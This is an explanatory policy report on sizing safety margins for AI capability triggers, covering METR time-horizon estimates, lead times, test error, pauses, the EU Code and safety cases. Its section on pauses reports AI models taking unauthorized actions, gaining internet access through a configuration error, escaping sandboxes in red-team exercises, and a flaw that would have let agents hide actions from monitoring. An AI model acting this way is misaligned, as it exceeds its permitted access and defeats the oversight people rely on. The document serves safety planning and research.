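The next table shows how these triggers would have worked if the developer had applied them to METR's estimates for public models. It uses the dates on which METR added each model to its published list. The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which reports that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was twice the previous leader's.

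| Trigger | First listed model above it | METR's estimate | Date added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | April 4, 2025 |
| 1.4 hours | o3 | 94 minutes | April 16, 2025 |
| 2.9 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | December 19, 2025 |
| 5.7 hours | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours | February 4, 2026 |
| 10.7 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 20, 2026 |

The best models of 2026 exceed all five triggers. A rule that sets the trigger at 5.7 hours instead of 1.4 hours delays it by about ten months. Raising the trigger from 5.7 to 10.7 hours adds only 16 days, because METR published two large gains in the same month.

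The fictional developer needs five months after a test result to make a decision and build its safeguards. With the 1.4-hour trigger, it would have finished in mid-September 2025. At that point, the best model on METR's January 2026 list was GPT-5, whose time horizon of 214 minutes is 5.5 doublings below the unsafe level. After setting aside 2.8 doublings for test error, the developer would have had 2.7 to spare, or about 11 months at the central pace, and acting that early would have had a real drawback.

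With the 5.7-hour trigger, the safeguards would have been ready in early July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was then 16 hours or more, at most 3.3 doublings below the unsafe level. Subtracting the same allowance would have left at most half a doubling. The central trigger would have narrowly worked for public models, but one period is weak evidence against a cap meant to prevent failures that happen one time in 20. Companies' unreleased models were also further ahead.

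The date on which a model reaches the 10.7-hour trigger can depend heavily on which tasks the analysis includes. METR puts Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes using all its tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes using only those it has kept private. If the developer had relied on the private tasks, no model would have set off the trigger until Mythos Preview in May.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the 5 percent cap. The starting point is the 1.4-hour trigger.

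| Input | Change | New trigger | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe level | 160 to 80 hours | 43 minutes | 1 doubling |
| Lead time | 8 to 10 months | 43 minutes | 1 |
| Lead time | 8 to 4 months | 5.7 hours | 2 |
| Test error | 2.8 to 4.6 doublings, for tests with a low token limit | 25 minutes | 1.8 |
| Weight on the fast case | 20 to 5 percent | 2.9 hours | 1 |
| Weight on the fast case | 20 to 30 percent | 43 minutes | 1 |

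Lead time is the most important thing a developer can change. At the fast pace, each month cut from the lead time raises the trigger by about 41 percent, and halving the lead time quadruples it. Better testing helps almost as much if the developer's tests are weak, but less if they are already thorough.

The unsafe level may be the most important input that a developer can do little about. Halving it moves the trigger by only one doubling, but estimates of harm vary so widely that the level could plausibly be off by a factor of four, which would move the trigger by two doublings.

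The trigger is 1.4 hours for any weight on the fast case above 5 percent and up to 25 percent, so advisers don't need to agree on an exact figure within that range. Above 25 percent, the chance of fast progress combined with a jump exceeds 5 percent, and the trigger drops to 43 minutes. The steps are this sharp only because the example has so few scenarios. With a full range of growth rates, the trigger would fall gradually as the weight rose.

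### When experts disagree about the fast case

Experts disagreed strongly about the fast case in late 2026. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled came from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Zvi puts the range around that estimate at about 1.3 to 3 times.

If the earlier pace was one doubling every four months and growth in the time horizon sped up in proportion, eight months would bring 2.6 doublings at the low end of that range, four at METR's central estimate and six at the high end. The developer's fast case would then match METR's central estimate for Anthropic. A company in the same position could hardly justify giving that case a weight of only 20 percent. Its worst-case margin would have to cover six doublings plus a jump, which would put the trigger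 at about 11 minutes.

This evidence warrants caution. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figures Naam cites on real research tasks also point to slower growth. But Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Daniel Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

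Some of these disagreements don't affect the margin. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. The fast case requires only a doubled pace for eight months, so someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will ever happen can still give that case considerable weight. A developer should therefore ask its advisers about the next eight months separately from the long run.

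The size of the margin also depends on how the developer combines the answers. Suppose that three of ten advisers expect a doubling time of seven months, five expect four months and two expect two months. The average is 4.5 months, which gives only 1.8 doublings over the lead time. Averaging the number of doublings each adviser expects gives 2.1. A margin based on either figure would be far too small if the two advisers who expect the fastest progress are right, because they expect four doublings.

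Averaging doubling times is worse because it gives slow forecasts too much influence. If the three slowest advisers changed their answer from seven months to 14, the average would rise to 6.6 months and the growth term would fall by about a third, to 1.2 doublings, even though nobody had changed their mind about whether progress might be fast.

The developer should average the probabilities instead. If half its advisers give the fast case a 5 percent chance and the other half give it 50 percent, the average is 27.5 percent, and the 5 percent cap requires the 43-minute trigger. Averaging gives a worried minority a lot of influence. Without jumps, one adviser in ten who gives the fast case slightly more than even odds would force the fast-case trigger, even if the other nine ruled it out. This follows from wanting to be safe 95 percent of the time, though it may seem unfair to the nine. A developer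 that finds it unacceptable should argue for a higher cap or show why the tenth adviser deserves less weight.

### The objection about false precision

Critics may object that a trigger of 1.4 hours looks scientific but depends on invented weights, a guessed elicitation gap and a noisy test. They are right that the test is noisy. A note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026), by one of the work's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. METR's David Rein has also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy", as Lee reports. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 2.5 doublings above the estimate, compared with the 1.8 that the fictional developer allows.

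Uncertainty this large is a reason to publish a rounded trigger, such as one to two hours, along with the assumptions behind it. The calculation is still needed, because any trigger implies assumptions about test error and growth. Suppose another developer with the same unsafe level and lead time chooses 20 hours because it feels cautious. That leaves a margin of three doublings. If test error takes up 2.8 of them, only 0.2 are left for eight months of growth, so the developer has in effect assumed that the time horizon doubles every 40 months, which would be hard to defend if stated openly. A 40-hour trigger would leave only two doublings, too few to cover even the test error.

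Van Dantzig faced the same objection about his doubled losses. He wrote that the responsible authorities should choose that factor because science could not supply it. But he also admitted that choosing estimates for the other uncertain values was rather arbitrary, and so "part of this ultimate decision already hides itself behind the selection of these constants". If the calculation is written down, the people who bear the risk can see which constants were chosen and argue for different ones.

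## What to do when no affordable margin is large enough

A developer that adopted the 1.4-hour trigger in late 2026 would find that its models had passed it long ago. If its best model has a time horizon of 40 hours, like GPT-6 Astra, the remaining two doublings don't cover the allowance for test error. Even if safeguards took no time, the trigger could be at most 23 hours, so the developer has to assume that its model may already be unsafe. A developer has a similar problem if progress accelerates so much that all future doublings fit within its lead time.

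Moving the trigger doesn't help in either case, but the developer can still change the other terms in the sum. It can shorten the lead time, slow the growth of its models, improve its tests, or raise the unsafe level by strengthening its safeguards. The table shows the effect that three ways of shortening the lead time would have in the running example. The central trigger covers steady growth and test error, and the last column applies the 5 percent cap with jumps included.

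| Change | Lead time | Central trigger | Trigger under the 5 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 5.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Treat a level as reached when tests can't rule it out | 7 months | 6.8 hours | 2 hours |
| Test every two weeks instead of every two months | 6.5 months | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Build the safeguards in advance | 4 months | 11.5 hours | 5.7 hours |
| All three | 1.5 months | 17.7 hours | 8.9 hours |

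With all three changes, test error and a possible jump take up 3.8 of the remaining 4.2 doublings, so working even faster would help little. A developer with a 40-hour model also needs better tests or stronger safeguards. Until it has them, the developer can only restrict the model's use and stop making it more capable.

### Building safeguards early

Safeguards take four of the eight months in the example, so building them in advance helps more than any other single change. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need the next level of protection, but the company started work because it expected that models in the near future might. When Opus 4 gave ambiguous results, Anthropic could switch the protections on at release.

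Building protections early moves the four months of work to before the trigger, so something else has to start it, such as a fixed date or a lower trigger. The developer also has to test the protections on today's weaker models, and they may not hold against a stronger one. If it sets aside a month to retest them on the new model, the lead time is five months and the central trigger falls from 11.5 to 9.7 hours.

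Building protections early mostly takes engineers' time, some of which is wasted if the danger turns out to be different from the one the developer prepared for. Switching the protections on has a larger downside, because they also affect harmless users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer can avoid much of this disruption by finishing the protections early and leaving them off until a model reaches the trigger.

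This option is no use for protections that nobody yet knows how to build, such as security against the most capable states.

### Testing more often

Testing every two weeks would shorten the wait by up to a month and a half, or about 0.4 doublings at the central pace and 0.75 at the fast pace. But hurried tests can underestimate a model's ability by enough to cancel that gain. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. If faster testing misses another half a doubling of ability, the developer is worse off at the central pace and only slightly better off at the fast one.

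A developer can limit this loss by running quick automated tests every two weeks and a thorough round whenever the quick tests show a marked improvement. It can also test partly trained versions of a model during a long run. Those versions haven't had the fine-tuning that makes a finished model useful, so a low score is weaker evidence than usual.

Tests can also be dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models that broke into outside organizations during Anthropic's evaluations were intentionally running without their normal cyber safeguards. Testers need to remove those safeguards to see what a model can do, so more frequent tests require better isolation.

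### How tests miss a threshold

More frequent checks help only if the tests can detect the change. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an AI system can cross a threshold unnoticed. It places all dangers on a single scale and assumes that tests can be ranked by the level they detect. A test for a level above the system's true ability never detects danger at that level, and a test for a lower level may or may not. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

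The important quantity is test sensitivity, *k*, which measures how likely the tests are to detect each further unit of danger. If sensitivity is constant and a model has gone *x* units past the threshold, then:

Chance that no test has noticed = e^(−*kx*)

The chance of having missed the crossing after one unit is 14 percent with *k* = 2 and 61 percent with *k* = 0.5. The delay therefore occurs because models must keep improving until they reach something the tests can detect.

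Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. If danger grows by one unit per period, the more sensitive of two sets of tests detects the crossing after half a period on average. A set a quarter as sensitive takes 1.5 periods and misses the crossing altogether just under 10 percent of the time. That rises to 40 percent if evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6. If the threshold itself lies where tests are scarce, even the more sensitive set misses the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

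This is another reason to put a trigger well below the unsafe level, since evaluators usually have more tests for lesser abilities. It also limits how much frequent checks can help, because in this model repeating an old test gives the same result, and only tests of difficulty between the previous ability level and the new one add information. If one unit of danger were one doubling of the time horizon, an average delay of 1.5 units would be six months at the central pace, however often the developer ran the same tests. The running example's 2.8 doublings for test error already cover a delay of that size, so adding the delay separately would count it twice.

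Uncertainty about future progress makes it hard to know which level of danger new tests should target. Bova and colleagues find that evaluators' estimates fall further and further behind if they build tests only for dangers close to the current frontier. If they build tests only around the threshold, they can't see models approaching it, and may cut spending because nothing alarming has appeared. The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between the two kinds of test. Evaluators who start late have to spend more in less time and know less about the trend.

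In the simulation of competition, companies invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as early release becomes more valuable. The tests remain accurate for a while because the early investment also paid for tests of higher capability levels. Once models exceed those levels, just past the threshold, the estimates become badly wrong. The tests' early accuracy makes this more dangerous because it gives people a reason to trust them.

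Bova and colleagues assume the fall in investment in their simulation, so the result can't show that competition has this effect in practice. They also concede that they can't yet work out how sensitive real tests are, and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. Still, something similar has happened to METR's time-horizon tasks, which became unreliable once models reached about 16 hours, though fast progress alone could explain that.

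### Smaller steps between models

A developer can limit how far a new model may go beyond the last one it fully tested. Suppose it allows half a doubling of the time horizon until the next test results arrive. In the example, the wait and the tests take three months, long enough for 1.5 doublings at the fast pace without the limit. The limit removes one doubling from the margin and raises the trigger under the 5 percent cap from 1.4 to 2.9 hours. At the central pace it removes only a quarter of a doubling, so it mainly protects against fast progress.

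Small steps between tests can delay a large training run. At the illustrative rate used earlier, half a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.75 doublings of effective compute, or a factor of about 1.7. A run that increased effective compute eightfold would have to stop for tests three times before it finished. If each round of tests took a month, the run would take three months longer.

Bova and colleagues suggest that a government could limit developers to small steps when models are nearing its threshold and past tests have tended to underestimate their capabilities. But a developer has to forecast the size of a step before taking it, usually from effective compute, and the forecast may be wrong. The limit also fails if a better way of using an existing model makes it much more capable without further training.

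Developers can also slow the feedback loop between one model and the next. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic began a trial in November 2026 in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities. It may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

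Such a wait lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation takes two months and brings one doubling, as in the fast case, adding 14 days to each cuts growth over eight months from four doublings to about 3.3. Adding 60 days cuts it to two, as in the central case.

Those figures assume that no other research continues during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months in total. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if companies kept applying it throughout the takeoff. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks they should be longer.

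It may also be hard to tell whether a company is complying with the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. A better monitoring system, for example, could serve both safety and capability work.

### Several triggers with graded responses

If cheap responses start at lower triggers than costly ones, each trigger has to cover only the lead time of its own response. In the running example, under the 5 percent cap, the triggers could be:

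| Trigger | Response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours | Start building protections | 8 months |
| 5.7 hours | Switch on the finished protections | 4 months |
| 6.8 hours | Pause training automatically if the protections aren't working | 3 months |

The pause has the shortest lead time because the developer has decided on it in advance. But the last two triggers are only a quarter of a doubling apart, or one month at the central pace, and the developer tests every two months, so it would often find in a single test that a model had passed both. To be useful as separate warnings, triggers should be at least as far apart as models are likely to advance between tests, which in this example is half a doubling at the central pace and a full doubling at the fast pace.

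OpenAI and Amodei have both proposed graded systems for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that the requirements for passing the first threshold should focus on whether developers can still monitor their models, since monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Under Amodei's checkpoints, a model that reached a given capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before the company could develop it further or release it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

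With graded triggers, somebody has to judge the evidence at every checkpoint. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable with today's methods and would prefer to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it would restrict safe and dangerous research alike. Graded triggers also give a company under pressure several chances to argue that the next response can wait.

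### Acting when tests can't rule a level out

Tests near a trigger often give unclear results, which people can spend weeks debating. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the main obstacles to good testing. Close to a deadline, staff may dismiss a warning as a false alarm and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. A policy that treats a capability level as reached unless the tests rule it out makes the stronger response the default during the debate.

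Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example. Anthropic already had such a rule, and according to the announcement quoted by Longterm Wiki, it had clearly ruled out the risks for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with the next level of protection while it kept studying the question. It did rule out the need for the level above that. The rule still distinguished between models, since Anthropic also ruled out the need for the stronger protections in the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

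OpenAI made similar decisions as a precaution, without definitive evidence. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. With Astra, the doubt was about the top level of its framework.

| Date | Model | What the company concluded | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the need for stronger protections | Released it with stronger protections against misuse and theft |
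| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry | Released it with the safeguards for that level |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated it as High in cybersecurity | Released it with the safeguards for that level |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Paused some work on the model |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Required stronger safeguards in development and before release |

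The Critical rating meant that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days after that rating, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The precautionary stage had given the company 25 extra days to prepare those protections.

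OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months, or six counting to the provisional finding in August. A developer that needed eight months to build its top-level safeguards and started at the High rating would have finished too late. The true interval may have been even shorter, because the High rating in February was a precaution and Astra may have reached the Critical level before anyone tested for it.

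In the running example, this rule saves the month that managers would spend waiting for a firm conclusion. But a developer that has already lowered its trigger to allow for test error should apply the rule only to doubts that allowance doesn't cover.

The rule becomes less useful when tests are too weak to rule anything out. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had passed the threshold. That is sensible when the precaution is a report, but if it were a pause, the company would have to stop for every new model until somebody built a better test.

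### What a pause stops

A complete pause stops a developer's models from becoming more capable while the developer builds safeguards. If the fictional developer paused completely as soon as its test results arrived, its models would advance for only three of the eight months, and the central trigger would rise from 5.7 to 13.7 hours. If the pause only halved the pace for the other five months, the trigger would be 8.9 hours. The trigger therefore depends heavily on which activities the pause covers.

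The pauses of 2026 were partial or short. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It cited the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the early evidence about Astra in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. It stopped developing new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back, which is a good rule because it ties the end of the pause to finished work instead of a date.

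In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet.

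OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed, so even a short pause helped. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the fixes.

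Anthropic's next pause was longer but narrower. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than 100 others, but that small-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

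Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. The delay is still useful because the next model will arrive later than planned and Anthropic will have six more weeks to secure its weights. But a developer that counted such a delay as six weeks without progress would overestimate its margin by more than five weeks.

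Outsiders also have trouble checking a pause. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

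A pause also doesn't stop rivals. If a competitor is two months behind and continues at the same pace, a company that stops completely for five months will end up three months behind it. The pause protects people from the company's own next model, but they may face the same danger from the competitor's, possibly with weaker safeguards. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Fear of falling behind was also Anthropic's main reason for changing its original commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

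How much this matters depends on how long the safeguards will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down enough to develop powerful AI safely. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If it does take many years, a company pausing alone could not wait long enough. If the missing safeguards are months away, as in the running example, a pause by one company or a few could last until they are ready, provided it also stops the research that would make the next model more capable.

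## Justifying the margin and keeping it under review

A written justification should let someone who didn't help choose the trigger redo the calculation, change any input they disagree with, and see how far the trigger moves. The justification for the running example would fit on a page.

| Part | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe level | 160 hours, with the present safeguards working | Invented for illustration; a real developer would cite its risk limit and its account of how harm could occur |
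| Unit | Doublings of the 50 percent time horizon | The danger comes from long projects that a model carries out alone |
| Lead time | 8 months | Dates of the developer's own past tests, decisions and safeguard projects |
| Growth and jumps | 4 doublings | Three scenarios with invented weights, and a 20 percent chance of a jump |
| Test error | 2.8 doublings | METR's interval for a comparable model, plus an assumed elicitation gap of one doubling |
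| Decision rule | At most a 5 percent chance of overshoot | A choice, with the name of whoever made it |
| Trigger | 1.4 hours | 160 hours, halved 6.8 times |

The last column distinguishes measurements from assumptions. Of the 6.8 doublings, only the 1.8 for sampling error come directly from a measurement, which METR made on another company's model. The developer should state this, because readers will otherwise think all 6.8 were measured.

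The document also has to list the conditions whose failure would void it, in terms somebody can check. For example, "No new model has more than twice the time horizon of the last one, tested two months earlier" is much better than "Progress stays steady", which is too vague. In the developer's fast case, the time horizon doubles exactly once in two months, so a bigger gain would mean either a jump or a pace faster than in any of the three scenarios. Each condition needs a named person who checks it and a response agreed in advance.

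### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a legal checklist. It sets out how makers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then apply a safety margin when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

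| What the margin must allow for | Examples in the Code | Place in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the source of the risk | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | 4 doublings for growth and jumps |
| Weaknesses in the assessment | Under-elicitation; the past accuracy of similar assessments | 2.8 doublings for test error; backtests of the growth term |
| Failing safeguards | Somebody circumvents, deactivates or subverts them | None so far |

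The last row exposes a gap in the example, since the developer set its unsafe level on the assumption that its present safeguards work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody defeats them before the new ones are ready, and that the unsafe level without them is 40 hours. Both figures are invented. If the safeguards hold, the 1.4-hour trigger carries a 4 percent chance of overshoot, as before. If they fail, the margin loses two doublings and the chance rises to 36 percent. The overall chance is then:

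0.9 × 4 percent + 0.1 × 36 percent = 7.2 percent

That is above the developer's 5 percent cap, so it would have to lower the trigger to 43 minutes, where the overall chance is 2 percent. A developer could instead set a lower unsafe level from the start, but it shouldn't do both.

The past accuracy of similar assessments is easy to overlook. A developer can meet the requirement to consider it by keeping its old forecasts and showing them beside the actual results. If its last three forecasts were all too low, it should widen the range of the next one, even if the trend line fits the data well.

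The Code sets no number for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A single figure would make little sense for companies that use different units and have different lead times, but the wording also lets a company with a tiny margin claim that it complies. METR (2025) offers companies a template framework derived from the Code, and one item in it is to include "appropriate safety margins", but a company could adopt that phrase without having a margin that anyone could check.

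Under Measure 7.2, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk before it puts a model on the market. The report must include details of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must already contain this justification. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries only as far as necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

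Measure 1.1 also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and to explain its assumptions. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution. Suppose the fictional developer's best model has a time horizon of 40 hours and the next tier starts at 160 hours, two doublings away. Under its three scenarios, the developer would reach that tier in 14, 8 and 4 months. With the weights used earlier, it would report a 20 percent chance of getting there within four months and 70 percent within eight, leaving out jumps and test error.

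The forecast matters because Measure 4.2 requires a company to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable. The measure doesn't define "soon", but a sensible reading is "within the lead time". By that reading, a developer with eight months of work ahead of it and a 70 percent chance of reaching the tier in that time has to act now.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's powers to enforce the law on general-purpose AI models were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the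 Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers include demanding information, obtaining access to models and recalling them.

California's SB-53 takes a different approach. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because ignoring a published 1.4-hour trigger would plainly break the framework, whereas a promise of "suitable margins" commits them to almost nothing. GovAI notes that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act, so vague frameworks can weaken more than one law.

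### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to AI and describe several kinds of argument. The simplest is inability, which means that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if somebody removed every restriction on it. The argument has six steps:

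1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team designs safe substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
4. The developer shows that such fine-tuning reliably draws out the relevant abilities.
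5. The developer argues that the model will still fail after it has learned from use or people have modified it.
6. The developer argues that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers and the model would be.

Much of the last two steps concerns future developments, such as better software tools. No test of today's model can settle them, so the developer needs a margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only an easy version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack.

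In the running example, a model with a one-hour time horizon is 7.3 doublings below the unsafe level. The developer needs a margin of 6.8 doublings, so the inability argument holds by half a doubling. For a model with a 40-hour horizon the argument fails, although no test has shown that model to be dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments of this kind as strong evidence and fairly practical, but weak at extending to more capable models. Such arguments fail for the models that most need a safety argument, because an AI system that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money to keep itself running and make copies of itself.

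The fourth step may weaken even earlier. Fine-tuning on human examples can miss an ability if the model would do the task differently, if there are too few examples, or if an advanced model resists the training. Researchers don't understand these conditions well.

Once the inability argument fails, a developer can argue for control, meaning that its safeguards would stop the model or its users from causing a catastrophe. The red team now attacks the safeguards, and the developer must also show that the weights are secure. This amounts to claiming a higher unsafe level. To keep the full margin of 6.8 doublings above a 40-hour model, that level would have to be about 4,500 hours, more than two years of a skilled person's work. No existing test measures tasks that long, so the developer would need direct evidence of how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

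A safety case can also leave out a danger without its readers noticing. Charles Haddon-Cave raised this concern in his 2009 review of the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod MR2, and proposed "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read both a safety case and a risk case written by independent experts, much as a court hears both sides in a trial. For a safety margin, this could mean giving a second team the same data and asking it for the lowest trigger it can defend. If the two teams' triggers are 1.4 hours and 20 minutes, for example, the regulator can look for the inputs that explain the difference.

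### The argument over Anthropic's 2023 threshold

A developer can choose a margin of the right size and still lose it later because people mix up the numbers. Anthropic's first policy led to a dispute over this kind of confusion.

In the main text of the 2023 policy, a model reached the next danger level for autonomy if it had a 50 percent success rate on tasks described in an appendix. The appendix, however, called the tests warning signs and presented the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. It also used the 50 percent mark to implement the safety buffer. When Anthropic later reported its tests of Claude 3 Opus, it called the same mark a "yellow line".

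An outside critic objected that Anthropic had turned the danger line into an early warning, which a model could pass without Anthropic responding as promised. Anthropic staff answered that only the vocabulary had changed. They said "yellow line" meant the score above which the company could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and that a model that passed it should get the stronger safeguards. The critic eventually withdrew the accusation after concluding that the policy had not clearly made the commitment in question. Anthropic acknowledged a related ambiguity about whether it could replace the sample tasks without revising the policy.

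The staff's reading makes more sense, because the tasks were deliberately easier than the danger they represented. But Claude 3 Opus did not pass the threshold, so the company never had to act on either reading.

The same confusion could do a lot of damage in the running example. Taking the 160-hour unsafe level for the trigger would leave no margin, while taking 1.4 hours for the unsafe level and applying the margin again would give a trigger of 46 seconds. A likelier mistake is to treat 1.4 hours as an early warning, so that passing it leads to another round of tests instead of new safeguards. At the fast pace, two months of tests would use up one doubling of the margin. A justification should always state the unsafe level and the trigger together, with the response that each one sets off.

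### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of the policy. The old version had fixed safety levels, each with required safeguards, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. The new version relies on published risk reports, in which Anthropic describes its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together and judges the overall risk.

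Anthropic also removed some of its old triggers. GovAI's review describes two earlier thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Only the higher threshold remains, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to explain, at the lower one, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A company that removes the lower of two triggers loses whatever warning time lay between them, even if the higher one stays where it was.

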